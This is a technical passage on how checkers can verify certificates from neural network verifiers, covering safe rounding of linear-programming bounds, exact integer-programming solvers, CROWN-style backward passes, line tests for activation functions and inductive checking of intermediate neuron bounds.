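Keil and Jansson (2006), in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, tested Jansson's method on 87 practical problems with up to 15,695 variables. Earlier research had found that 71% of the problems in this collection are ill-conditioned, meaning that a tiny change in the data can greatly change the answer. With the solver lp_solve, the relative error of the safe bounds was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ for almost all problems. Keil and Jansson considered this about the best one could expect, because the solver's own tolerance was 10⁻⁹. An older version of lp_solve gave worse bounds.

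*Verified Linear Programming* (Keil, 2006) reports results for 89 problems, 86 of which had at least one missing limit. The method found a finite lower bound for 76 of them, with a median relative error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ and a median time of half the original solve. It found a finite upper bound for only 35, with a median time of 5.3 times the original solve. These problems are minimisations, so an upper bound requires a point that provably satisfies every constraint. Proving that a margin is positive requires only the lower bound.

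Neural network verification problems resemble the few problems with limits on every variable. On such problems, the method needs no repeated solving and gives the same bound as Neumaier and Shcherbina's method. On FIT2D, one of these problems, computing the lower bound took 0.3% of the solving time, and the lower and upper bounds agreed to about five parts in a billion.

### Approximate proofs of a contradiction

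The correction also repairs Farkas vectors. The target is now 0 instead of gᵀv, so the residual is r = −Aᵀλ, and the same proof gives

0 ≤ λᵀb + (greatest value of rᵀv within the limits).

If the right-hand side is negative, no point satisfies the constraints. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) credits Neumaier and Shcherbina with safe certificates of this kind as well.

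In the example, the negated property is −h1 − h2 ≤ −3.5. The multipliers are 1 for this constraint, 0.3333 for each upper line and 1.3332 for x1 ≤ 1, so λᵀb is 3.3330 − 3.5 = −0.1670. The residual is again 0.0001 for each hidden neuron and adds at most 0.0004 in total. The sum is therefore at most −0.1666, which is still negative, so the contradiction stands.

Marabou's check already includes this correction, although its original checker did not round safely.

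Multiplying a Farkas vector by 1,000 also multiplies the contradiction and the residual by 1,000, so a checker can't judge the vector by comparing its residual to a fixed tolerance such as 10⁻⁶. It has to compute the corrected total and test its sign.

Steffy and Wolter compared two ways of discarding an infeasible case in branch and bound. One repairs the approximate proof of infeasibility. The other constructs a bound that passes a known cut-off, beyond which the case no longer matters. The second was about 4% faster on their problems. A neural network verifier always has a cut-off, because it can close a case once the margin is provably positive. In the empty case from the previous section, the constraints imply 0 ≤ −0.5. Adding twice this to the interval bound h1 + h2 ≤ 4 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 3, or f ≥ 0.5. So a checker that accepts only bounds on the margin can close empty cases too, although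 the producer still has to find the contradiction.

### Repairing the multipliers

Instead of paying for the residual with the variables' limits, one can change the multipliers until the dual equations hold exactly. This is the purpose of project-and-shift, the method that Steffy and Wolter introduced for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Solving such a program by branch and bound produces thousands or millions of similar linear programs, so the method does its expensive work once, at the start:

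1. It selects a set S of constraints whose multipliers can correct any residual.
2. It factorises the matrix of their coefficients in exact arithmetic, so that later systems of equations with this matrix are quick to solve.
3. It finds a corrector, an exact dual solution in which every multiplier belonging to S is strictly positive.

For each later linear program, the projection step computes the residual exactly and solves for the change in the multipliers of S that cancels it. If this change makes some multipliers negative, the shift step mixes in just enough of the corrector to make them all nonnegative. The result still satisfies the dual equations exactly, because a mixture of two exact solutions is also an exact solution.

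In the example, S can contain the two upper lines and the bounds x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1. Their approximate multipliers are 0.3333, 0.3333, 1.3332 and 0, in that order. Correcting each hidden neuron's residual of 0.0001 adds 0.0001/3 to the multiplier of its upper line, and the multiplier of x1 ≤ 1 must then increase by 0.0004/3. The projection therefore restores the exact values 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, and no shift is necessary.

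Steffy and Wolter tested the method on 59 mixed-integer programs that the solver SCIP could solve in floating-point arithmetic within two hours. The residual correction was certain to work on only 28 of them, because the other 31 had variables with missing limits. Project-and-shift worked on 57. For a single linear program, project-and-shift took a geometric mean of 2.7 seconds, while solving the program exactly took 1.3 seconds. Over whole search trees, however, project-and-shift was faster. On the 49 problems that every setting solved, its mean total time was 453 seconds, compared with 846 seconds when SCIP solved every linear program exactly.

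The residual correction was much faster still where all the limits existed. Steffy and Wolter compared the methods on 24 such problems:

| Method of bounding each case | Mean solving time |
|---|---|
| Floating point, no safety | 58.4 s |
| Residual correction | 77.0 s |
| Project-and-shift | 385.0 s |
| Exact linear programming | 510.4 s |

For a network on a bounded box, these results favour the residual correction. This method also keeps the checker small because it needs no factorisation or stored corrector.

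Exact solving is still useful when the margin is very small. If the constant in the example were 3.33334 instead of 3.5, the relaxation would prove the property with a margin of less than 0.00001. The checker would reject multipliers of 0.3333, which would give f ≥ −0.00006, but 0.333333 would be accurate enough. The producer would have to compute the more accurate multipliers, while the checker's steps would stay the same.

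*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs for exact solvers. QSopt_ex repeats the calculation at increasing precision until its answer passes a test in rational arithmetic. SoPlex refines an approximate answer step by step, which is typically faster but can fail on badly conditioned problems. Casablanca and colleagues prove that with enough precision and suitable tolerances, a floating-point simplex solver makes the same choices as an exact one. Their algorithm can also stop early, once it has exactly valid primal and dual solutions whose values differ by at most a chosen δ. A neural network witness needs only the dual solution.

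### Evidence from integer programming

Some neural network verifiers encode the state of each unstable neuron as a 0/1 variable and solve the resulting mixed-integer program. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding errors make some verifiers systematically exploitable. They suggested using a solver with directed rounding, which would be sound but only "nearly complete", because safe rounding can make it miss a proof with a very small margin. They also pointed out that an exact solver is not enough if the program that computes the neuron bounds and writes the constraints still rounds.

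Hoen and Gleixner studied how often floating-point branch and bound goes wrong. They ran SCIP on 57 easy problems and 50 numerically difficult ones, with a three-hour limit per problem, and checked the decision at every leaf. They first tried the methods that needed the least computation, including the residual correction, and called an exact linear programming solver only when the others failed. The table gives the results for one of their two runs.

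| Problems | Leaves | Confirmed in floating point | Needed the exact solver | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all | 19,952,937 | 93.76% | 2.85% | 0.0002% |
| Easy, some variables unbounded | 424,881 | 65.18% | 29.89% | 0.0002% |
| Difficult, all | 8,389,838 | 99.69% | 0.27% | 0.005% |
| Difficult, some variables unbounded | 71,221 | 94.89% | 3.86% | 0.001% |

Quick checks were enough for the great majority of leaves, and missing variable bounds explain much of the rest. On the easy problems, only about 40 leaves in 20 million were wrong, but one wrong leaf can reverse the verdict. On the difficult problem AIM-200, SCIP got one of 7,414 leaves wrong and reported that no solution existed, although an exact solver found one. A neural network verifier that made this mistake would declare a false property proved. On several other difficult problems, SCIP accepted solutions that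 slightly violated the constraints. Tightening its tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ removed many of these errors but not all, and it made the search trees larger.

Exact integer programming solvers have combined floating-point and exact arithmetic for more than a decade. Eifler and Gleixner (2021) still regarded a solver by Cook, Koch, Steffy and Wolter as the state of the art. It switches between several safe bounding methods. SCIP gained an exact mode in its regular release in November 2025. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mode solves most linear programs in floating point and then makes the bounds safe by the residual correction or project-and-shift. It uses an exact linear programming solver when these methods fail, as the correction can when a variable is unbounded, and at selected points where a tighter bound speeds up the search.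 SCIP can also write a proof for a separate program to check, in which each bound is a weighted sum of earlier constraints.

Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with its default floating-point mode and with a floating-point version limited to the exact mode's features, using a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one version solved, the exact mode solved 161, the limited version 235, and the default 342. On the 153 runs that all three solved, the exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the limited version and 6.8 times as long as the default. Safe bounds account for only part of the slowdown. The exact mode also searched about two and a half times as many cases as the limited version, partly because exactly valid solutions are harder to find.

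When the exact mode closes a case, it can also add up the constraints, weighted by the multipliers that closed the case, and keep the resulting inequality. This inequality may let it close other cases without solving another linear program. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) explains how to do this safely in floating point. If a variable can't be negative, lowering its coefficient in a "≤" constraint keeps the constraint true. Raising the coefficient requires adding the increase times the variable's upper limit to the right-hand side. In the example, this turns 0.9999 (h1 + h2) ≤ 3.3330 into h1 + h2 ≤ 3.3334, the same result as the residual correction.

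This learning, together with a safe method for tightening the variables' limits, reduced the exact solver's running time by 23% in tests on 132 problems with three random seeds each. The rounding complicates the written proof because the stored multipliers no longer produce the learned constraint exactly. Borst and colleagues use a separate program to fill in the missing terms afterwards, only for the constraints that the proof uses.

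### Conic programs

Some relaxations use more than linear inequalities. Semidefinite programming, for example, requires a matrix of variables to have no negative eigenvalues. It is a form of conic programming, in which the variables must lie in a convex cone. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) extends safe bounds to such problems. The method again loosens the bound by any violation of the dual conditions multiplied by the largest possible size of the variables, so the bound holds regardless of the solver's accuracy.

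Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, recently used a bound of this kind to improve two results in pure mathematics. They raised the proven lower limit for one constant from 1.28 to 1.2937 and for another, from the Erdős minimum overlap problem, from 0.379005 to 0.37912. Their problems contain irrational coefficients, so even the stored constraints are slightly wrong. For the problem of minimising cᵀx subject to Ax + s = b, with s in a cone, and an approximate dual solution y, the safe bound is

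−bᵀy − (ρ + ε_A‖y‖₁ + ε_c)X − ε_b‖y‖₁.

Here ρ is the largest absolute value among the entries of the dual residual, and ε_A, ε_b and ε_c bound the rounding errors in A, b and c. X bounds the size of the optimal solution, and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the multipliers. Kim and Pilanci evaluate the whole expression in interval arithmetic with outward rounding. They must also show that y lies in the dual cone. For a semidefinite constraint, this requires a verified matrix factorisation because computed eigenvalues can have the wrong sign. These steps do not test whether the constraints hold for the original problem. An AI coding agent proposed the new constraints, a second agent looked for counterexamples, and human reviewers made the final judgment on whether the constraints were valid.

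## Checking the linear bounds of CROWN-style verifiers

CROWN-style verifiers bound the margin by working backwards from the output. Each step replaces the current lower bound with one that depends on an earlier layer. A checker can repeat this calculation if it has the lines the verifier chose to bound the ReLUs. These lines also determine dual multipliers, so this witness is closely related to the ones already described.

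### The backward pass

Suppose the pass has established that f ≥ aᵀh + d for every input in the box. Here h lists the outputs of a ReLU layer, a holds their coefficients and d is a constant. At the last hidden layer this holds with equality, because a and d come from the definition of the margin. The layer's pre-activations are z = Wy + b, where y lists the outputs of the previous layer, or the network's inputs. The pass moves the bound back one layer as follows:

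1. For each neuron j, it chooses a line sⱼzⱼ + tⱼ. If aⱼ is positive, the line must lie below the ReLU, because a smaller hⱼ makes the margin smaller. If aⱼ is negative, the line must lie above the ReLU.
2. It replaces hⱼ with the line. The coefficient of zⱼ becomes mⱼ = aⱼsⱼ, and the constant grows by aⱼtⱼ.
3. It replaces z with Wy + b. The new coefficients are Wᵀm, and the constant grows by mᵀb.

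An always-active neuron uses the line z and an always-inactive one uses the line 0, so neither loses any accuracy. At the inputs, the bound has the form f ≥ aᵀx + d. The pass then minimises this over the input box, which gives

f ≥ d + Σ max(aᵢ, 0) · (lower limit of xᵢ) + Σ min(aᵢ, 0) · (upper limit of xᵢ).

In the example network, both hidden neurons have coefficient −1, so both use the upper line (2/3)z + 2/3.

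| Stage | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Definition of the margin | 3.5 − h1 − h2 |
| After inserting the upper lines | 13/6 − (2/3) z1 − (2/3) z2 |
| After inserting the weights | 3/2 − (4/3) x1 |
| After minimising over the box | 1/6 |

The input x2 drops out when the pass inserts the weights, because its coefficients in z1 and z2 have opposite signs.

When a skip connection makes a layer feed two later layers, the backward pass must add the coefficients from both before it goes further back, and it must count each constant only once. A checker that counted a positive constant twice could accept a false property. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ implementation that passes each constant along only one of the branches.

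DeepPoly (2019) does the same calculation under another name. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), DeepPoly stores two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions, L and U, for each neuron. It replaces each neuron with L or U depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient.

### Searching for lower slopes

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound h ≥ αz, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The choice of α therefore affects only how tight the bound is.

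The example's margin never uses a lower line, because both coefficients are negative. Consider instead f′ = 1.5 + h1 − h2 on the same network, whose true minimum is also 0.5. Neuron 1 now has a positive coefficient and needs a lower line. The backward pass gives

f′ ≥ 1/6 − |α − 2/3|.

With α = 0 the bound is −1/2, and with α = 1 it is −1/6, so neither proves the property, but any slope between 1/2 and 5/6 does.

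α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It looks for the maximum over α of the minimum over x, and moves any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. If it starts at α = 1 in the example, the bound improves as α falls, and a step of 0.25 leads to α = 0.75. This already proves f′ ≥ 1/12. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the case with no search steps, where a simple rule sets each α to 0 or 1. Each search step costs a full backward pass.

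The checker needs only the final slopes, so the producer can use any search method, however crude. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this search into branch and bound, but it prints the formula with a minimum over α where there should be a maximum. A program that followed the misprint would search for the slopes that give the loosest bounds, but those bounds would still be valid.

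Xu and colleagues found this method much faster than linear programming, which is why producers prefer it. On the deepest of their three image classifiers, their verifier took 82 seconds per property on average and timed out on 1.6% of properties. BaBSR, which solves linear programs, took 2,855 seconds and timed out on 54%. Their verifier also explored about four times as many cases as BaBSR.

A witness should contain the slopes, because the algorithm's name and settings don't determine them. LeCates and Wu compared their program, Luna, with auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN, using 20 search steps and the same learning rate for both. On a CPU, the average width of Luna's output bounds was narrower on five of eleven benchmarks and wider on two.

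### A line test without division

The checker only has to verify that the upper line it received, sz + t, lies on or above the ReLU everywhere between l and u. The slope s doesn't have to be exactly u/(u − l), a value the producer usually has to round.

For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive. The gap sz + t − ReLU(z) is a concave function of z, because ReLU is convex and a straight line minus a convex function is concave. A concave function on an interval has its minimum at one of the ends. The ReLU equals 0 at l and u at u, so the line is valid exactly when

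s·l + t ≥ 0 and s·u + t ≥ u.

The test takes two multiplications, two additions and two comparisons. It has no division, so if s, t, l and u are dyadic rationals, every intermediate result is too, and the checker can compute it exactly.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 2. A producer that rounds 2/3 up sends s = t = 0.6667. At the lower end the line is 0, and at the upper end it is 2.0001, so it passes. Both neurons can use it, and the backward pass gives

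f ≥ 3.5 − 2(0.6667) − 0.6667(2 x1 + 1) ≥ 0.1665.

With s = t = 0.6666, the line is at 1.9998 when z = 2, below the neuron's output of 2, so the checker rejects it. Without this test, the line would give f ≥ 0.1670, which is above the relaxation's true minimum of 1/6.

The producer can compensate for the rounded slope by raising the intercept. For any slope s, the smallest valid intercept is the larger of −s·l and (1 − s)u. For s = 0.6666, this intercept is 0.6668, and the resulting bound is f ≥ 0.1666. The checker can also compute the intercept itself, with any rounding upward, so that a badly rounded slope can weaken the bound but not invalidate it.

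The test's result depends on the intermediate bounds. A line that passes on one interval also passes on any interval inside it, but may fail on a larger one. If the checker could justify only u = 2.1, it would reject s = t = 0.6667, because the line is 2.0668 at that point, below the ReLU's value of 2.1.

Lower lines need one more comparison. The gap ReLU(z) − sz − t is convex, so its minimum can lie inside the interval, but it consists of two straight pieces that meet at z = 0. Checking l, 0 and u is therefore enough:

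s·l + t ≤ 0, t ≤ 0 and s·u + t ≤ u.

With t = 0, these conditions reduce to 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, the range that α-CROWN searches.

### What the producer can export

A producer can send the slopes alone, complete lines, or the coefficients at every layer. The checker needs the intermediate bounds in each case.

| Witness | Numbers per backward pass | Work for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes only | One per unstable neuron | Compute the intercepts and repeat the pass |
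| Slopes and intercepts | Two per unstable neuron | Test the lines and repeat the pass |
| All coefficients | About three per hidden neuron, plus the input coefficients | Check each layer separately |

Verifiers usually store only the lower slopes, because l and u determine the upper line. If the producer sends only the lower slopes, the checker has to divide to find the upper ones. Sending the upper slopes too avoids this, since the intercept formula above has no division.

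When the producer sends only one line per neuron, it may send a lower line where the checker requires an upper one, for example if it computes a coefficient of 10⁻⁹ when the exact value is −10⁻⁹. The checker can then use 0 ≤ h ≤ u instead, which loosens the bound by at most 10⁻⁹ times u at that neuron.

Sending all the coefficients avoids the problem. For a neuron with coefficient a, the producer claims that a·ReLU(z) ≥ mz + e on the whole interval. Both sides consist of straight pieces that can bend only at 0, so three comparisons settle the claim whatever the sign of a:

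m·l + e ≤ 0, e ≤ 0 and m·u + e ≤ a·u.

The checker then compares Wᵀm with the coefficients the producer sent for the previous layer. Rounding makes them differ slightly, so the checker uses that layer's limits to correct the bound for the difference, as in the residual correction. For instance, the line 0.6667z + 0.6667 gives the coefficient −1.3334 for x1. If the producer writes −1.3333, the remaining −0.0001 x1 lowers the bound by at most 0.0001.

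With this larger witness, the checker can process the layers in parallel, because they no longer depend on each other's results. It still has to multiply by the weight matrices. Exact arithmetic is also easier, because each layer starts from the short numbers in the witness, whereas the numbers grow longer with every layer when the checker repeats the whole pass exactly.

All three witnesses are small for a single backward pass. In a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the pass from the margin has at most 300 slopes. The passes that compute intermediate bounds add many more. Luna stores separate slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts, and for lower and upper bounds. For the six-layer network, that comes to at most 1,050 slopes each for the lower and upper bounds if all the neurons in a starting layer share slopes, or 37,800 each if every starting neuron has its own.

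The slopes at the end of Luna's search may not reproduce the final intermediate bounds, because Luna keeps the best bound found for each neuron, and different neurons can reach their best bounds at different steps. A producer that exports slopes for these bounds must save the slopes used to compute a bound whenever that bound improves.

Complete lines are a good default because they require storing only one extra number per unstable neuron, and the checker doesn't have to construct anything. Slopes alone are better when storage matters more than the few extra operations.

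### CROWN bounds as dual solutions

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that CROWN's backward pass, like Wong and Kolter's dual network, computes a feasible solution of the relaxed network's dual linear program. The multipliers can be read off from the coefficients:

| In the backward pass | In the linear program |
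|---|---|
| Negative coefficient aⱼ of hⱼ | Multiplier −aⱼ on the upper line |
| Positive coefficient aⱼ with slope α | Multiplier αaⱼ on h ≥ z and (1 − α)aⱼ on h ≥ 0 |
| Coefficient mⱼ of zⱼ | Multiplier −mⱼ on the equation z − Wy − b = 0 |
| Coefficient aᵢ of input xᵢ | Multiplier \|aᵢ\| on the lower limit if aᵢ is positive, on the upper limit if it is negative |

All the multipliers on inequalities are nonnegative because α lies between 0 and 1. The multipliers also satisfy the dual equations. At a neuron with a positive coefficient, the two lower constraints contribute αaⱼ + (1 − α)aⱼ = aⱼ, which matches the coefficient of hⱼ. This leaves a term in zⱼ, and substituting the equation for zⱼ replaces it with terms in the previous layer. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, and the multipliers on the input limits cancel the terms left at the input.

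For the original margin f, the multiplier on each upper line is 1, and the multiplier on x1 ≤ 1 is 4/3. The earlier table of dual multipliers has 1/3 for the upper lines because all their coefficients are tripled there. For f′ with α = 0.75, the multipliers are 0.75 on h1 ≥ z1, 0.25 on h1 ≥ 0 and 1 on the upper line of neuron 2. So the slope α is the share of a neuron's multiplier that goes to h ≥ z.

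An LP solver's dual multipliers can also be converted into slopes for the backward pass. If the solver assigns multipliers p to h ≥ 0 and q to h ≥ z, the slope is q/(p + q). This conversion fails if the same neuron's upper line also has a nonzero multiplier, because the backward pass allows only one line per neuron. By complementary slackness, an optimal dual solution has such a combination of multipliers only if the optimal point has z = l or z = u, where the upper line meets the ReLU.

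A checker for dual multipliers can accept CROWN results after a simple conversion. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the evidence they construct and describes α,β-CROWN as producing a dual certificate at each node of its search. An LP solver's multipliers usually leave a residual because of rounding, whereas a checker that repeats CROWN's backward pass computes the later multipliers itself, so they match the lines it was given. If a line is rounded, as in 0.6667z + 0.6667, the multipliers belong to a slightly looser linear program that uses the rounded line, and the line test proves that this program is valid.

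The formula that Salman and colleagues print for the bound adds the intercepts of the upper lines, weighted by their multipliers, when it should subtract them. In the example these terms total 4/3, so the correct formula gives 3.5 − 4/3 − 2/3 − 4/3 = 1/6. The printed formula gives 17/6, which is not a valid lower bound because the network's output can be as low as 0.5, so a checker that used this formula would accept false properties.

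#### The condition of fixed intermediate bounds

The correspondence holds for one fixed set of intermediate bounds l and u, because these appear in the constraints of the linear program. Xu and colleagues state that the best slopes can reach the LP optimum for the same l and u. They also show that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program built from the initial l and u. α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes used to compute l and u, which tightens the relaxation. An LP solver can't do this, since treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

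In one example, optimised slopes soon gave a better bound than the original linear program, and a new linear program built with the improved bounds l and u was slightly better still. This is consistent with duality, because the final backward pass is a dual solution of the new program. The witness must therefore include the final l and u, or enough information to derive them. The correspondence between the backward pass and a dual solution also changes when a verifier splits neurons, because the plain backward pass has no multiplier for a split constraint such as z ≥ 0. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds this multiplier.

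Better multipliers can tighten the bounds only up to the limit set by the relaxation. Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, with the tightest intermediate bounds the relaxation allows, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, was trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, a single-pass method with fixed slopes left 71.3% of test images unproved. The exact linear programs left 61.6%, and an exact integer programming method with a one-hour limit left 34.4%. For a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the figures were much closer, at 18.3%, 17.2% and 14.5%. Many true properties of ordinarily trained networks therefore have no witness of this kind unless the verifier splits the problem into cases.

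### Smooth activations, products and softmax

The backward pass works for any function that has a linear lower and upper bound, and only the checker's local test changes from one function to another. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies the pass to sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU, and to the products inside LSTMs and transformers. On one network with sine activations, its branch-and-bound method raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

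The ReLU test works because the gap between a line and a ReLU can reach its minimum only at known points, but for a sigmoid the minimum can be anywhere in the interval. For example, suppose the line 0.235z + 0.5049 is proposed as an upper bound on the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for z from −1 to 2. An endpoint test would accept the line because it is above the sigmoid at both ends (0.2699 against 0.2689 at z = −1, and 0.9749 against 0.8808 at z = 2). But at z = 0.5 the line is 0.6224 and the sigmoid is 0.62246, so the line is not a valid upper bound.

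A better test uses the shape of the sigmoid, which is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. On the convex part, comparing the line with the sigmoid at l and 0 is enough, for the same reason as with a ReLU. On the concave part, the producer can supply a point p, ideally where the line comes closest to the curve. The tangent at p lies on or above the concave part, so the checker only needs to show that the proposed line lies on or above the tangent. Because both are straight, comparing them at 0 and u is enough.

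With p = 0.5, the tangent is 0.50496 at z = 0 and 0.97497 at z = 2. The line 0.235z + 0.505 passes because it is above the tangent at both points, with values of 0.505 and 0.975, and above the sigmoid at z = −1, where the line is 0.270 and the sigmoid is 0.2689. Lower lines require the mirror image of this test, and tanh requires no separate test because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

Li and colleagues describe similar rules for bounding the sine function with lines. Where sine is concave, α,β-CROWN uses the secant, the line through the two endpoints, as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound. Where sine is convex, it uses a tangent as the lower bound and the secant as the upper bound. If the interval contains both concave and convex parts, it uses tangents for both bounds. A checker can test these lines by dividing the interval at the points where sine switches between concave and convex.

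Even with a good test, the checker can't compute these functions exactly. If z is a nonzero fraction, eᶻ is irrational, so the checker needs lower and upper limits that provably enclose the true value. The code that computes these limits becomes part of the trusted computing base unless the checker also tests its results. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) treat external libraries such as Arb as possible sources of these limits in *TORCHLEAN*, a framework for the proof assistant Lean.

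An arbitrary activation function may not divide conveniently into convex and concave parts. *LinSyn* (2022) first finds a candidate upper bound that may be wrong, then looks for the lowest value of the gap between the bound and the function. If that value is negative, raising the bound by its size makes the bound valid. Finding a guaranteed lower limit for the gap is the hard part, because general solvers such as Z3 don't support all nonlinear operations and the problem may be undecidable for arbitrary functions.

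If the function is increasing, the checker can divide the interval into small cells and compare the line's lowest value in each cell with the function's highest. This works only if there is a gap between the line and the function. In the sigmoid example, with a gap of at least 0.001 everywhere, equal cells would have to be about 0.004 wide, so the checker would need about 700 of them. The tangent test needs the sigmoid's value at only two points.

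A checker can test a linear bound on a product exactly. Suppose a producer claims that xy ≤ px + qy + r on a box. The right side minus the left is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed, so its minimum is at a corner and the checker needs four comparisons. The McCormick bounds that Li and colleagues give for α,β-CROWN pass this test. For x and y between −1 and 2, one of these bounds is xy ≤ −x + 2y + 2. At the corners (−1, −1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (2, 2), the right side is 1, −2, 7 and 4, and the product is 1, −2, −2 and 4.

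Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Its bounds are harder to check because every output depends on every input. Salman and colleagues proved that a layer's tightest relaxation reduces to separate bounds for each output, but their proof assumes that no two outputs share an input, so it doesn't cover softmax. Checking a bound at the corners of the input box is not enough either, because softmax is curved in each input.

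A checker can avoid the problem by treating softmax as a sequence of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products. The exponential is convex, so an upper line needs only the endpoint test and a lower line needs a tangent. The reciprocal allows exact tests. For positive y between l and u, the line sy + t is an upper bound on 1/y exactly when l(s·l + t) ≥ 1 and u(s·u + t) ≥ 1. If s is negative, the line is a lower bound whenever t² ≤ −4s.

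This only helps if the producer uses the same sequence. Some verifiers may bound softmax directly to get a tighter result, and separate bounds on the four operations may be too loose to confirm it. The producer would then also have to supply a proof of the direct bound.

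## The bounds on hidden neurons that a witness depends on

A line that bounds a ReLU is valid only between l and u, so the checks described so far depend on these two bounds being correct. Li and colleagues' theorem on backward propagation and the corresponding lemma in *Beta-CROWN* both assume valid relaxations.

### A false bound that passes every other test

Change the constant in the example network to 2.9, so that the margin is 2.9 − h1 − h2. The property is now false, because the input (1, 0) gives −0.1. Suppose the producer claims that z1 and z2 lie between −1 and 1, although both can reach 2. The upper line for each neuron becomes h ≤ (1/2)(z + 1). It passes the line test on the claimed interval, with a value of 0 at z = −1 and 1 at z = 1. The backward pass then gives

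2.9 − h1 − h2 ≥ 1.9 − (1/2)(z1 + z2) = 1.4 − x1 ≥ 0.4.

A checker that repeats this calculation in exact arithmetic also gets 0.4. Converting the result to dual multipliers doesn't reveal the error either, because the multipliers are nonnegative and the coefficients cancel as they should. The error is in the lines, which give an upper bound of 1.25 for each neuron at (1, 0), where the actual output is 1.5. These two errors of 0.25 account for the difference between 0.4 and −0.1.

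An ordinary bug could cause this error. The claim u = 1 is true on the half of the box where x1 ≤ 0, so a producer could make the error by splitting the box and then using that half's bounds for the whole. An interval that is too wide, by contrast, loosens the relaxation but keeps it valid.

### Induction over the layers

The checker can avoid this problem by establishing the bounds in order, starting from the input box:

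1. The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are weighted sums of the inputs, so interval arithmetic gives their exact limits, apart from rounding.
2. Once the checker has accepted limits for layers 1 to k − 1, every line that passes the line test there is valid for every input in the box. A backward pass from a neuron in layer k uses only those lines, so it gives true limits for that neuron. The checker accepts the claimed l and u if they are no tighter than these limits.
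3. After the last hidden layer, the same argument applies to the margin.

The false claim above fails at the first step, because the checker computes an upper limit of 2 for z1 and rejects u = 1.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α-CROWN as a recursion of this kind. A valid bounding procedure for one layer gives the intervals for the next, and those intervals make the next relaxation valid. The procedure runs twice for each neuron, once on the neuron's weights to get the lower limit and once on the negated weights to get the upper limit.

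The order matters because a bound must not be used to prove itself. In the example, z1 ≤ 1 implies h1 ≤ 1, and h1 ≤ 1 implies z1 ≤ 1. Both implications are correct, but a checker that let each bound justify the other would accept both bounds, even though both are false.

Layer order rules out such circular dependencies as long as information flows only forward, but some verifiers also reason from later layers to earlier ones. Marabou, for example, can derive a bound on a neuron's input from a bound on its output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), which bounds the set of inputs that lead to a given output, uses an assumed constraint on the output to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. These bounds can therefore depend on later layers, and a single pass from front to back is not enough. A witness can handle both cases if it lists the bounds in the order the producer derived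 them and each bound relies only on earlier entries.

### Intervals or backward passes

The simplest way to justify l and u is to recompute them by interval bound propagation. The witness then needs no data for them, and recomputing them takes about as much work as running the network twice. George and colleagues use interval bounds in their certificates for α,β-CROWN results.

The disadvantage of interval bounds is that they are loose from the second layer onward. Suppose the original f = 3.5 − h1 − h2 were the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer. Its true range is 0.5 to 3.5, so the neuron is always active. Intervals give −0.5 to 3.5, so the neuron is treated as unstable, and the upper line of its relaxation lies as much as 7/16 above the ReLU. A backward pass gives f ≥ 1/6, which shows that the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation.

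According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest approach is to run such a backward pass for every neuron, treating each one as the output of a smaller network. The backward pass is usually called CROWN-IBP when its intermediate bounds come from intervals, and CROWN when they come from further backward passes (*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024).

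Salman and colleagues describe a compromise in which the pass stops at an earlier layer whose bounds are already known and treats that layer as the input. This takes less computation but loses the dependencies between neurons that come from layers further back.

A checker that repeats the backward passes can use a fixed rule for the lower slopes, such as 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise. The witness then contains no slopes, but the bounds may be looser than the producer's. To reproduce optimised bounds, the checker needs slopes or dual multipliers for each neuron. The multipliers can also come from a linear program, which took Salman and colleagues years of processor time, but checking one set takes about as much work as one backward pass.

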